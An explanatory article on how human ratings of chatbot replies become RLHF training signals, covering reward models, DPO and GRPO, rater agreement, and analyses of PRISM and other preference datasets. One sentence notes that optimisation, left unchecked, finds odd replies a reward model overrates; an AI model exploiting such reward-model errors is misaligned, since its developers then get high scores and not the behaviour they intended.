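# Turning human ratings of chatbot conversation into alignment training signals

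## How ratings of chatbot replies become a training signal

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models that companies train in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This makes it fluent but not yet very useful as an assistant. Human raters then read replies and record which ones they like, and developers use a training procedure to make replies of that kind more likely. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

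*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to language, had people pick the best of four responses to a prompt. OpenAI later extended the method to general instructions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to judge replies and used their judgements to train a model called InstructGPT. The contractors preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Language models now supply some of the judgements, though Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest systems.

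When raters pick one reply over another, they judge its length, layout and warmth as well as its facts, usually with a single click.

### From two replies to a score

Suppose a user types, "My sister hasn't spoken to me since Dad's funeral. Should I write to her?" The chatbot generates two candidate replies. Reply A says yes and suggests a short letter that avoids the old argument. Reply B says how painful that sounds and asks whether the sister has given any sign of wanting contact. Raters read both replies and choose one.

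A single comparison provides little information, so developers collect many. Ouyang and colleagues first had contractors write example answers to about 13,000 prompts, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. Contractors then ranked between four and nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking is efficient because ordering four replies yields six pairwise comparisons, and ordering nine yields 36.

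These comparisons train the reward model, a language model altered so that it puts out a number instead of text. Most developers link its numbers to the raters' choices with the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A scores 1 point more than B, exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the probability is 1/1.37, or about 73%. A lead of 3 points gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged. A score can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with the score of another reply to the same message.

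Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the choices that raters actually made come out as probable as possible. If 73 of 100 raters pick reply A, the best-fitting gap is 1. The same gap would result from 100 people who all lean weakly towards A and waver, and from a population split between 73 people who firmly want advice and 27 who firmly want sympathy. Bradley-Terry scores cannot distinguish the two cases. (Where raters conflict, the scores rank replies by Borda score, the average share of raters who prefer a reply to another candidate, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show for an idealised reward model with unlimited data.)

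### From a score to a changed chatbot

The chatbot now writes replies to fresh messages, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chatbot so that its scores rise. Left alone, this process tends to find odd replies that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift and maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the message, y the reply, π the chatbot in training and π_ref the chatbot it started as. The KL term (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the two have moved apart. For each reply that the new chatbot writes, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the reply has become, then average. A reply that has become ten times likelier costs 2.3β. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the chatbot near the kind of text on which the reward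 model is accurate, and it stops the chatbot from collapsing into a few high-scoring answers.

The size of β determines how strongly training favours higher-scoring replies. At the exact optimum, each reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β). Suppose the starting chatbot wrote A and B equally often, and A scores 1 point higher. With β at 1, the trained chatbot picks A over B 73% of the time, which matches the split among raters. With β at 0.1, the odds in favour of A are about 22,000 to 1. Real training moves towards the optimum but stops short of it. Halpern and colleagues warn that errors that look minor in the reward model can grow large at this step.

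Developers can pursue this objective in several ways. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Rafailov and colleagues devised Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. At the objective's optimum, a reply's score depends on the ratio of its probability under the trained chatbot to its probability under the starting chatbot. Substituting that ratio into the Bradley-Terry formula leaves only the two chatbots' probabilities, so developers can train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Each update raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one, with the largest changes for pairs the chatbot currently ranks in the wrong order.

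Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps the scoring but drops the value model, a second large network that PPO uses to estimate the expected score. GRPO samples a group of replies to the same message (64 in that work), subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score and divides by the standard deviation. Training then makes replies that scored above the group's average more likely. In a group of four, scores of 1, 1, 3 and 3 become −1, −1, +1 and +1, and so do scores of 1.0, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.2. A slight difference in tone can therefore count for as much as a large difference in quality if it is the only difference in the group.

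### What each form of judgement discards

Raters can also score replies on a slider instead of choosing between two. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 21 language models, participants scored each reply on a 100-point slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Unlike a choice between two replies, these scores show how much a participant preferred one reply to another. However, one person's 70 may mean the same as another's 90, and a score doesn't show whether the person liked the reply for its advice or its sympathy.

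Scoring each quality separately on a 5-point scale addresses that last complaint. A rater can give reply B a 5 for compassion and a 2 for reasoning. But these scores don't show how much compassion the rater would give up for better reasoning. The scale is also coarse. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analysed HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset in which raters scored the overall helpfulness of each reply from 1 to 5. On such a scale, two replies can both deserve a 3 even though the rater would readily choose one over the other.

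A choice between two replies records which one the rater preferred, but not how strongly, or whether either reply was good. Some interfaces also let raters indicate the strength of their preference. Anthropic's early work used an 8-point scale for this, but according to Lambert, the developers still reduced the answers to a binary signal before training the reward model. A thumbs up or down provides even less information, because it is one bit about a single reply, with no alternative for comparison and no reason attached.

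These differences can change the result. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected both ratings and rankings of the same replies and found pairs where the two conflicted. In one pair, the people doing the ranking preferred one reply for its density and found the other dull. Even a single set of slider scores can support opposite conclusions. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) found that curiosity in a reply raised its chance of getting the top score in its set but was associated with slightly lower scores overall. A developer who trains on the top-scoring replies would therefore reach the opposite conclusion about curiosity from one who trains on the scores themselves.

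### Qualities with no answer key

Kyrychenko and colleagues took their definitions of curiosity and other qualities from Perspective, a classifier that Google's Jigsaw unit built for online comments. Perspective estimates the probability that a text shows a given quality. The table paraphrases four of the definitions and adds an invented line of reply to the message about the sister.

| Quality | Meaning | Example |
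|---|---|---|
| Respect | Shows appreciation or deference, or grants that another person's position is valid | "Leaving it alone for now would be a reasonable choice too." |
| Compassion | Shows concern or support for what someone feels | "Losing your father and then your sister's company must be very hard." |
| Curiosity | Asks or clarifies in order to understand a person or idea better | "What happened between the two of you at the funeral?" |
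| Reasoning | Makes specific, well-argued points without provocation | "A letter gives her time to think before she answers, which a phone call would not." |

A program can mark a chatbot's answers to math problems. In the mathematical training that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) studies, the reward is 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 if it is not. A program can also check whether a reply follows some instructions about form, such as a request that every sentence start with the letter g.

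There is no reference answer for compassion. A program could count question marks as a stand-in for curiosity, but "Does that make sense?" contains one and shows no interest in the user, and a chatbot rewarded for question marks would soon overuse them. The right amount of compassion also depends on the occasion. Condolences suit the message about the funeral but not a question about spreadsheets. Perspective produces a score automatically, but it learned from people's labels, so its scores still rest on human opinion. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* says developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer, such as when judging which of two tones is kinder. The value of such a signal therefore depends partly on whether people agree.

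### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement flatters raters, because people who click at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two raters label 100 replies as compassionate or not. Both say yes to 70 and both say no to 10, so they agree on 80%. But each rater says yes to 80 replies in all, and two people who did that at random would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most there could have been:

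κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each rater had said yes half the time, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

Ouyang and colleagues reported that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which they called quite high. Corrected for chance agreement, that is a kappa of about 0.45, assuming that either reply in a pair is equally likely to win and that ties are impossible. For two more recent datasets, Zhang and colleagues report kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

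Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters, taking into account the size of their disagreements. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it works with any number of raters and with missing scores. For example, two raters might score three replies on a 5-point scale, giving 1 and 2 to the first, 3 and 3 to the second, and 5 and 4 to the third. The squared differences are 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.67. Across all pairs of the six scores, regardless of reply, the squared difference averages 4, so alpha is 1 − 0.67/4, or 0.83. If the scores were instead 1 and 5, 3 and 3, and 5 and 1, the raters would still match exactly on one reply in three, but alpha would drop to −0.67, which is worse than chance.

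Alpha can be very low for conversational qualities. Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator in the Loop*, report an alpha of 0.193 for curiosity when crowd raters labelled news-site comments in isolation. Seven raters who had refined the definitions together in training, and who met weekly to discuss hard cases, reached 0.625. These were two separate labelling projects, so the discussions may not account for the whole gain. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, also point out that raters can agree with one another while all misunderstanding the concept in the same way. The seven raters could therefore have reached higher agreement by learning to share a mistaken idea of curiosity.

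### Error, different readings and different values

Raters may disagree over the two replies about the sister for at least three reasons. A tired rater may have skimmed reply B and missed its question, which is an error. Two careful raters may have read the message differently, one as a request for a yes or no and the other as a plea for comfort. Or they may have read it the same way but want different replies, because one of them thinks a chatbot shouldn't offer condolences.

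*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noise, which includes mistakes and unclear guidelines, from signal, which comes from people's beliefs and experience. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) adds that in training, a model can learn systematic variation, such as a group's consistent way of reading a kind of text, but not random mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues tried to count the causes of disagreement between raters, who clearly disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Errors in the replies, which some raters missed or minded less, contributed to 14% of the MultiPref disagreements and 24% of the HelpSteer2 ones. Underspecified requests contributed to 20% and 22%. For example, when one user told the chatbot to pretend to be a database server, one reply described itself as a server and the other produced a command prompt, and both are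 reasonable readings of the request. Differences over length were the most common cause, at 38% and 44%, but they count as differences in values only if values include taste. The percentages overlap because a disagreement can have several causes. They also depend on the researchers' own interpretations, and when three of them labelled the same examples, their agreement, measured by kappa, was just under 0.6.

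Each source of disagreement needs its own remedy. Training raters reduces errors and a better-worded task reduces misreadings, but neither will reconcile people who want different things from a chatbot. Harvey and colleagues describe managers who treated all low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of raters, which does nothing to fix an unclear task. Developers commonly make a less obvious version of the same mistake when they take a majority vote before fitting the reward model, because training then treats a three-to-two split the same as a unanimous vote.

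## Which conversational qualities predict high ratings in the PRISM dataset

PRISM participants scored replies on a 100-point slider, and the dataset links each person's scores to a profile of that person. This shows who preferred what, which a majority vote would hide. Participants received no guidelines about what makes a good reply, so their scores reflect their own taste more than a company's instructions.

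### How PRISM collected its ratings

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through the crowdwork site Prolific in November and December 2023. The sample still leans White, Western and educated.

Participants first answered a survey about themselves and how they wanted AI to behave. Most agreed strongly that replies should be factual and fluent. Their answers varied much more on whether a model should reflect their own values or cultural perspectives, averaging 54 out of 100.

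They then talked to chatbots, usually in six conversations, two of each of three types. In unguided conversations they could raise anything, and many asked about recipes, travel or popular culture. Values-guided conversations had to be about something important to them, such as work, religion or a relationship. Controversy-guided conversations had to be about a subject on which people around them would disagree, and abortion, gender identity and the Israel-Palestine conflict came up often.

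Up to four of 21 language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, replied to each opening message. The participant scored every reply on the slider. The interface recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that earlier scores wouldn't influence later ones. The model with the highest score then continued the conversation, and the participant chose between two of its replies at each later turn.

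Kirk and colleagues also instructed the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, because length sways ratings and long replies tire people. PRISM therefore tests what models prioritize when space is short. In 50 words, a reply to the message about the estranged sister can offer proper sympathy or proper advice, but it is hard to fit both.

### Turning replies into numbers

Kyrychenko and colleagues analysed the 7,960 English-language conversations in PRISM, which came from 1,394 people. Of these conversations, 3,093 were unguided, 2,440 were values-guided and 2,427 were controversy-guided. The researchers used Perspective to score each opening message and the models' replies on a scale from 0 to 1.

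Respect, compassion, curiosity and reasoning had the meanings given earlier. The study added three more qualities from the same family, which Jigsaw calls bridging attributes because it associates them with constructive talk between people who disagree:

- Affinity means referring to interests, motives or outlooks that the writer shares with someone else.
- Nuance means bringing in several points of view, or useful detail and context, to give a full picture.
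- A personal story is an experience that the writer offers in support of a point.

The eighth score was for toxicity, which Perspective defines as rudeness or unreasonableness that tends to make people leave a conversation.

Reasoning and nuance scores had a correlation of about 0.9, so a regression could not reliably separate their effects. Kyrychenko and colleagues multiplied the two scores to make one variable, so a reply that scores 0.8 on both gets 0.64.

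They then ran two kinds of regression, one predicting whether a reply scored highest among the replies offered and the other predicting the logarithm of its slider score. In both, the coefficient for a quality describes how the prediction changes when that quality goes from 0 to 1 and the other Perspective scores stay the same.

Some people rate everything generously, and some models write better replies overall, so the study used mixed-effects regressions, which give each user, conversation and model its own baseline. Without the model baselines, an apparent preference for reasoning could just be a preference for GPT-4, if GPT-4 reasoned more than other models. Adding the model baselines improved the fit considerably.

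### What predicted a high rating

The table gives the coefficients for all conversations combined and the change each implies when a quality rises by 10 points (for example, from 0.3 to 0.4). "Unclear" marks results that did not meet the study's threshold for evidence.

| Quality of the reply | Coefficient for being top-scored | Change in odds per 10 points | Coefficient for the score | Change in score per 10 points |
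|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning × nuance | 1.036 | +10.9% | 1.217 | +12.9% |
| Compassion | −0.097 (unclear) | −1.0% | 0.176 | +1.8% |
| Curiosity | 0.324 | +3.3% | −0.159 | −1.6% |
| Respect | −0.095 (unclear) | −0.9% | −0.057 (unclear) | −0.6% |
| Affinity | 0.129 (unclear) | +1.3% | −0.023 (unclear) | −0.2% |
| Personal story | −0.441 | −4.3% | −0.650 | −6.3% |
| Toxicity | 0.729 | +7.6% | −0.659 | −6.4% |

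These percentages differ from the published ones because Kyrychenko and colleagues used an inexact shortcut. A coefficient of 1.036 means that going from 0 to 1 on reasoning and nuance multiplies the odds of coming top by exp(1.036), or 2.82, a gain of 182%. They divided this by ten and reported 18.2% for a 10-point rise. But the gains compound over the ten steps, so the exact figure for each is exp(0.1036) − 1, or 10.9%. Similarly, the reported 23.8% rise in score should be 12.9%. The shortcut overstates every increase and understates every decrease, so the reported 4.8% fall in score for personal stories should be 6.3%.

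The corrected effects are modest. If a reply has a one-in-four chance of coming top, a 10-point rise in reasoning and nuance increases that chance to about 27%. The same rise would increase a reply's score from 60 to about 68. No other quality has nearly as large an effect on scores, and the ranking of the qualities doesn't depend on the shortcut.

The preference for reasoning was strongest where people expected disagreement. Each additional 10 points for reasoning was associated with 8% higher odds of coming top in unguided conversations, 14% in values-guided ones and 16% in controversy-guided ones (coefficients of 0.766, 1.304 and 1.453, respectively).

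Compassion raised scores slightly but did not clearly make a reply more likely to come top. Its effect on scores was larger in unguided and values-guided conversations (0.274 and 0.299) than in the pooled data, and unclear in controversial ones, as expected if compassion suits only some conversations.

Respect had no clear effect on either outcome in the pooled data, though the estimates leave room for small effects in both directions. The one clear result came from controversy-guided conversations, where more respectful replies got lower scores (−0.363). This may be because Perspective counts deference as respect, and a chatbot that declines to discuss abortion usually does so deferentially. Kirk and colleagues found in their own analysis that refusals lowered scores, as did phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", though by less. Kyrychenko and colleagues did not include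 refusals in their regressions, so participants may have disliked the chatbot's failure to answer rather than its respectful tone.

Each regression produced 4,000 plausible values for every coefficient, and the study counted a result as clear if more than 100 times as many values fell on the expected side of zero as on the other. For toxicity and coming top, the ratio was 142 to 1, so 28 of the 4,000 values were on the wrong side. That is good evidence of the effect's direction but little evidence of its size. The study also tested whether curiosity was positive for one outcome and negative for the other, which suggests that the researchers chose the expected direction after seeing the estimates. Choosing the direction this way makes the threshold about twice as easy to pass. The intervals that the paper labels as 95% are only as wide as 90% intervals. A true 95% interval for the toxicity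 coefficient would run from about 0.17 to 1.29.

### How a reply can win more often and score lower

Curiosity and toxicity both raised a reply's chance of ranking first while lowering its expected score. A quality that divides people can have both effects, because some rate it highly and others rate it poorly.

Suppose a blunt reply competes with three bland ones that always score around 60. Four users in ten give the blunt reply 90, and the other six give it 10. It ranks first in 40% of conversations, above the 25% expected by chance, but its average score is 42. The study took logarithms of the scores, which gives low scores even more weight and reduces the blunt reply's average to the equivalent of about 24.

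How a developer turns these ratings into pairs determines what the chatbot learns. If the developer pairs the top reply in each conversation with each of the other three, the blunt reply wins 12 pairs and loses 6 over ten conversations. If the developer uses all six possible pairs from each conversation, the blunt reply wins 12 and loses 18. A reward model fitted to the first set would favour bluntness, and one fitted to the second would penalise it, although both sets come from the same ratings. Training only on pairs that include the top reply is therefore risky when a quality is divisive, because those pairs leave out how badly the reply did when it lost. Kyrychenko and colleagues likewise suggest that fine-tuning on pairwise preferences may miss important details of what people think.

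The regressions don't establish that toxicity and curiosity are divisive, and the curiosity result has other possible explanations. A vague opening message may draw clarifying questions from several models and low scores for all of them, in which case the questions didn't lower the scores. The conversation baselines remove some of this effect, but probably not all. PRISM's rules may also have helped curious replies win, because participants had to continue for at least one more turn with the model they scored highest, and a question is easier to continue from. Kirk and colleagues looked at a reply's final punctuation instead of its curiosity score and found that replies ending in a question mark got higher scores. The two analyses may disagree because asking "Would you like to know more?" after a full answer differs from asking a question instead of answering.

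The data behind the toxicity result probably include very few toxic replies. Kirk and colleagues put the share of toxic content in PRISM at 0.06%. If the same share holds for the 68,371 scored replies, only about 40 of them were toxic. The regression also used small differences in toxicity scores, but a 10-point rise was rare, so the result is weak evidence that people like rude chatbots.

### Differences between users, and users' influence on replies

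Kyrychenko and colleagues next checked whether the coefficients for scores varied with age, gender, ethnicity and the wish for an AI that reflects one's values. They split each variable into two groups, which is crude because people who put the values slider at 49 and at 51 ended up in different groups.

Users under 45 marked down toxic replies and personal stories more than older users did, with differences of −0.864 and −0.318. The toxicity difference is larger than the pooled coefficient, so the penalty for toxicity may come mostly from younger users.

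People who wanted AI to reflect their values gave less weight to reasoning and nuance (a difference of −0.294) and more to curiosity (+0.220). They almost certainly still preferred well-reasoned replies, because the difference for reasoning is small compared with the pooled coefficient of 1.217. The difference for curiosity could matter more, because it is larger than the pooled penalty of −0.159, so chatbots that ask questions may not lose points with these users at all. A plausible reason is that a chatbot can hardly reflect someone's values without finding out what they are.

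White participants gave more weight to reasoning and nuance than other participants did (+0.305). No difference between men and other participants passed the threshold, nor did any group difference in the weight given to compassion, respect or affinity. The study describes preferences for these three qualities as relatively consistent across groups, though its tests may have missed real differences.

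The researchers also reported that users who write toxic messages give higher scores to toxic replies. The coefficient for the reply's toxicity was −0.659, and the interaction between the user's toxicity and the reply's toxicity was +0.244. If the two combine in the usual way, the penalty for a toxic reply shrinks to −0.415 when the user's message has the maximum toxicity score. So even very toxic users would, on average, score a toxic reply below a civil one. Kyrychenko and colleagues worry that a chatbot personalised to such a user could create a feedback loop of negative content. Their results support a milder version of that worry, because such a user's ratings would still discourage toxicity, though less strongly.

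A loop could also start with the user, because the models tended to echo the tone of the opening message. A message 10 points higher in compassion drew replies about 11 points higher in compassion. Affinity, reasoning, nuance, respect and personal stories also carried over, though less strongly. Curiosity did not. Curious messages drew slightly less curious replies and more reasoned ones, presumably because the natural response to a question is an answer.

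User messages that scored 10 points higher in toxicity got replies that scored about 2 points higher in toxicity, but also about 3 points higher in compassion. The models may have treated angry users as if they were upset. Respectful messages got replies with less compassion and more personal stories.

Kyrychenko and colleagues conclude that users can set the tone of a conversation. The data fit that conclusion, but the subject of a message could produce the same pattern even if the chatbot doesn't copy the user's style. Someone who writes about a friend's illness will probably sound compassionate, and so will any sensible reply. The similarity in tone also makes the ratings harder to interpret, because users who write warmly mostly choose among warm replies, and their scores reveal little about how they would have rated cold ones.

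### Whether Perspective measures the same thing in a chatbot

All of these results depend on a classifier that Jigsaw built for online comments. According to Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic later used the classifier to check their models' output. In an interview that Slashdot excerpted, Lucy Vasserman of Jigsaw said, "Our goal is really around humans talking to humans," and added that applying the tool to AI called for some care.

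When a person in a comment section describes caring for a sick parent, the story is a kind of evidence. A chatbot has no parents, so its story is invented unless it is writing in someone else's voice. Participants who gave such replies low ratings may have been objecting to a falsehood, so we can learn little from their scores about whether people like personal stories.

*Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity* (Saltz, Jalan and Acosta, 2024) found a different pattern in comments written by people. In the experiment, 460 American news readers saw comments on two New York Times articles. Some saw them in the usual order, and others saw the ones that Jigsaw's classifiers scored highest for constructiveness, curiosity or personal stories. Under an article about New York restaurants, personal stories made the comments seem more informative, by about 0.3 points on a 4-point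 scale. Readers liked hearing about "true experiences people have had", which a chatbot can't supply.

The effects of curiosity also differed between the two studies. In the comments on a political opinion piece, it raised perceived informativeness from 2.13 to 2.65 and made readers more confident that other commenters would treat them with respect. It brought no clear gain under the restaurant article, where people wanted recommendations. In PRISM, curious replies gained most in unguided conversations and had no clear advantage in controversial ones, where their scores were lower. A fellow citizen's question about politics can show an open mind, but the same question from a chatbot may feel like a delay to someone who came for an answer. The news readers judged a whole comment section and PRISM's participants judged single replies, but the contrast is still a good reason not to apply findings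 about human comments to chatbots.

According to a TIME report that beSpacific excerpted, older classifiers needed millions of labelled examples to detect even simple kinds of toxicity, but large language models made it much cheaper to detect subtler qualities. Saltz and colleagues describe how Jigsaw trained the early bridging classifiers. Between 3 and 10 crowd raters tagged each of several thousand comments, and the label for each quality was the share of raters who saw it, so 6 out of 10 became 0.6. Jigsaw then trained a version of Google's PaLM 2 model to predict the labels.

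On comments held back from training, the curiosity classifier had an AUC of 0.873, meaning it would rank a comment that showed curiosity above one that didn't about 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier for personal stories scored 0.957. The one for constructiveness, defined in almost the same words Perspective later used for reasoning, scored 0.857. Saltz and colleagues left compassion, nuance and respect out of their experiment because those classifiers performed less well at the time. Jigsaw may have improved them by April 2024, when it released the full set, still labelled experimental.

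Random error in a quality's score usually pulls its regression coefficient towards zero, so a quality that people value but a classifier detects badly can appear unimportant. This may partly explain why respect showed no clear pooled effect. Even the seven trained raters who worked with Schmer-Galunder and colleagues had trouble agreeing on these qualities, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.489 for respect and 0.442 for empathy, and classifiers trained on labels like these inherit a lot of uncertainty. The coefficients therefore reflect both how much participants valued a quality and how well Perspective detected it.

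*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and found several further problems, mostly with its toxicity scores. Perspective scores a text without its context, so "What happened between the two of you at the funeral?" would get the same curiosity score as a reply to the message about the sister or to a question about spreadsheets. The toxicity scores also don't correspond to any real-world quantity, such as the share of readers who would find a comment toxic, so "10 points more toxic" has no fixed meaning outside the regression.

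In Jigsaw's own early tests, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because they named an identity, which may help explain the puzzling success of toxic replies. PRISM's controversial conversations often dealt with gender, sexuality and religion, and toxicity clearly raised a reply's chance of coming top only in those conversations. Some of the winning replies may have been frank answers that named the groups under discussion without being rude. Reading the high-scoring replies would settle this better than another regression. Hartmann and colleagues also note that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text. The 50-word cap should have kept most of PRISM's replies below that limit, though long user messages could have exceeded it.

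Because reasoning and nuance are merged into one score, it is unclear which of them predicts higher ratings. Kyrychenko and colleagues tried to separate the two statistically and found roughly equal coefficients, but with a correlation of 0.9 there was little independent variation. The combined score may also stand in for things that Perspective doesn't measure. A reply that answers the question will usually look better reasoned than a refusal, and 50 words allow more detail than 20. Kirk and colleagues found that longer replies scored higher even under the cap, although length, formatting, refusals and closing questions together explained only 6% of the variation in scores. Kyrychenko and colleagues did not control for length in their regressions. To show that reasoning itself earns higher ratings, a study would need people to score versions of the same reply with and without the reasoning,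 at the same length.

Such an experiment would soon need a different scoring tool, because Perspective will be available only until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw is offering no direct help with moving to a replacement. Kyrychenko and colleagues have posted their data and code, so others can still rerun the regressions on the stored scores, but after the shutdown nobody will be able to score newer chatbots' replies with the same classifiers and compare the results. Perspective's makers had already retrained it without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues recount that when other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. They have archived scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets and asked Jigsaw to release the models themselves.

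## What other preference datasets reward in tone and style

Perspective can only score qualities that Jigsaw trained it to detect. Newer studies of preference data label replies with a large language model instead, because it can look for any trait that someone can describe in a sentence. These studies cover several datasets, including PRISM, so they show whether the PRISM results hold with a different labeling tool and in other datasets.

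### Measuring a trait with an LLM judge

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, start from pairs of replies in which a person has already picked a favourite. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads each pair and marks which reply shows a given trait more, such as politeness. It can also answer "both" or "neither". The researchers collect these marks for 40 traits and compare them with the human choices, using a measure they call strength:

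strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which one reply shows the trait more than the other. Kappa (κ) is again agreement beyond chance, but Findeis and colleagues fix chance agreement at 50% because the judge sees the two replies in random order.

Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, and the judge labels one reply as clearly politer in 400 of them. People chose the politer reply in 280 of those 400, or 70%. Relevance is 400 / 1,000, or 0.4, and kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.4. The strength is their product, 0.16. A negative strength would mean that people tended to choose the less polite reply.

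A much slighter preference can have the same strength if it applies to nearly every pair. On Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two chatbots' replies and vote, one reply was wordier than the other in 96% of pairs. Visitors chose the wordier reply only about 58% of the time, but the strength of this preference is also 0.16.

### What people chose in three datasets

The table shows some of the strengths that Findeis and colleagues report. The Arena figures are based on 10,000 English conversations from the summer of 2024, and the MultiPref figures combine ratings from experts and non-experts.

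| The reply... | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| has more structured formatting | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| is more verbose | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| is more factually correct | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| makes more confident statements | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| uses more formal language | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| is more empathetic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| is more polite | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
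| ends with a follow-up question | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| admits limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| is more concise | −0.09 | −0.29 | −0.23 |

Length is at or near the top of what every dataset rewards, even PRISM, which has a 50-word cap. This strengthens the suspicion that part of the reasoning effect in PRISM is a preference for longer replies.

Formatting has a higher strength in Arena than in PRISM because Arena replies differ in formatting more often, not because Arena visitors care more about headings and lists. The judge saw a difference in formatting in 71% of Arena pairs and only 20% of PRISM pairs, presumably because there is little to format in a 50-word reply. When the replies did differ, PRISM participants chose the more structured one about 73% of the time and Arena visitors about 62%. Strength is a good guide to what a reward model will pick up from a dataset,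 but it doesn't reliably show how much the raters care about a feature.

Arena visitors rewarded politeness less than raters in MultiPref and PRISM did. They had plenty of chances to reward it, since one reply was politer in 42% of Arena pairs, but they chose the politer reply only about half the time. The politer reply won about 70% of such pairs in MultiPref and about 63% in PRISM. Arena visitors were also nearly indifferent to empathy. Perhaps people who bring their own questions to a website care less about manners than people recruited to judge replies, though differences in the questions and chatbots may also explain the results.

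These results help explain some puzzles in the PRISM regressions. When one PRISM reply drew a conclusion without full reasoning, participants chose the other reply about 72% of the time. Only 4% of pairs differed in this way, but the preference supports the finding that people value reasoning. In the roughly 2% of pairs where one reply was more offensive, participants chose the less offensive one about 71% of the time, so the apparent advantage of toxic replies probably came from something other than rudeness.

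In MultiPref, two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged every pair, so the dataset also shows how preferences differ by type of rater. Findeis and colleagues split the human judgements into four sets. The strength of the preference for verbosity was 0.30 and 0.32 in the expert sets, 0.37 in both non-expert sets and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. The preferences for formatting (0.22 to 0.29) and formal language (0.10 to 0.17) followed the same order. All the raters leaned the same way, so a developer who replaces people with GPT-4 Turbo gets similar but slightly exaggerated preferences. The researchers suggest that non-experts and AI judges follow simpler rules of thumb. Experts may also pay more attention to whether a reply is right, which a list of style traits doesn't measure well.

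### Finding traits without a preset list

A list of 40 traits can only reveal preferences that somebody thought to look for. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), from the same group, avoids this limit by deriving readable principles from the preference data. A language model reads individual pairs and proposes principles that might explain the choices. Software then clusters similar proposals, and AI annotators test the ones that remain.

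Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, find the recurring differences statistically before any language model names them. They work in four steps:

1. They convert each reply into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one reply's numbers from the other's.
2. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to rebuild this difference from 32 features. On average only about four features are active for a pair, which pushes each feature to stand for one recognisable contrast.
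3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is very active and describes the contrast, for example "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results don't match its activity.
4. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes a reply's chance of being the preferred one, holding the difference in word count constant.

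The first three steps, which don't use the human choices, show what a dataset can measure. People can't express a preference about something on which the two replies never differ. Participants in PRISM and a newer dataset, Community Alignment, got the same instruction to talk about their values. PRISM's replies came from 21 models and differ mainly in style and in whether the chatbot engages with the subject. Community Alignment's replies came from one model prompted to offer diverse values, and they differ in content, such as whether a travel tip is cheap or luxurious. A developer would learn little about tone from Community Alignment, however many people rated it.

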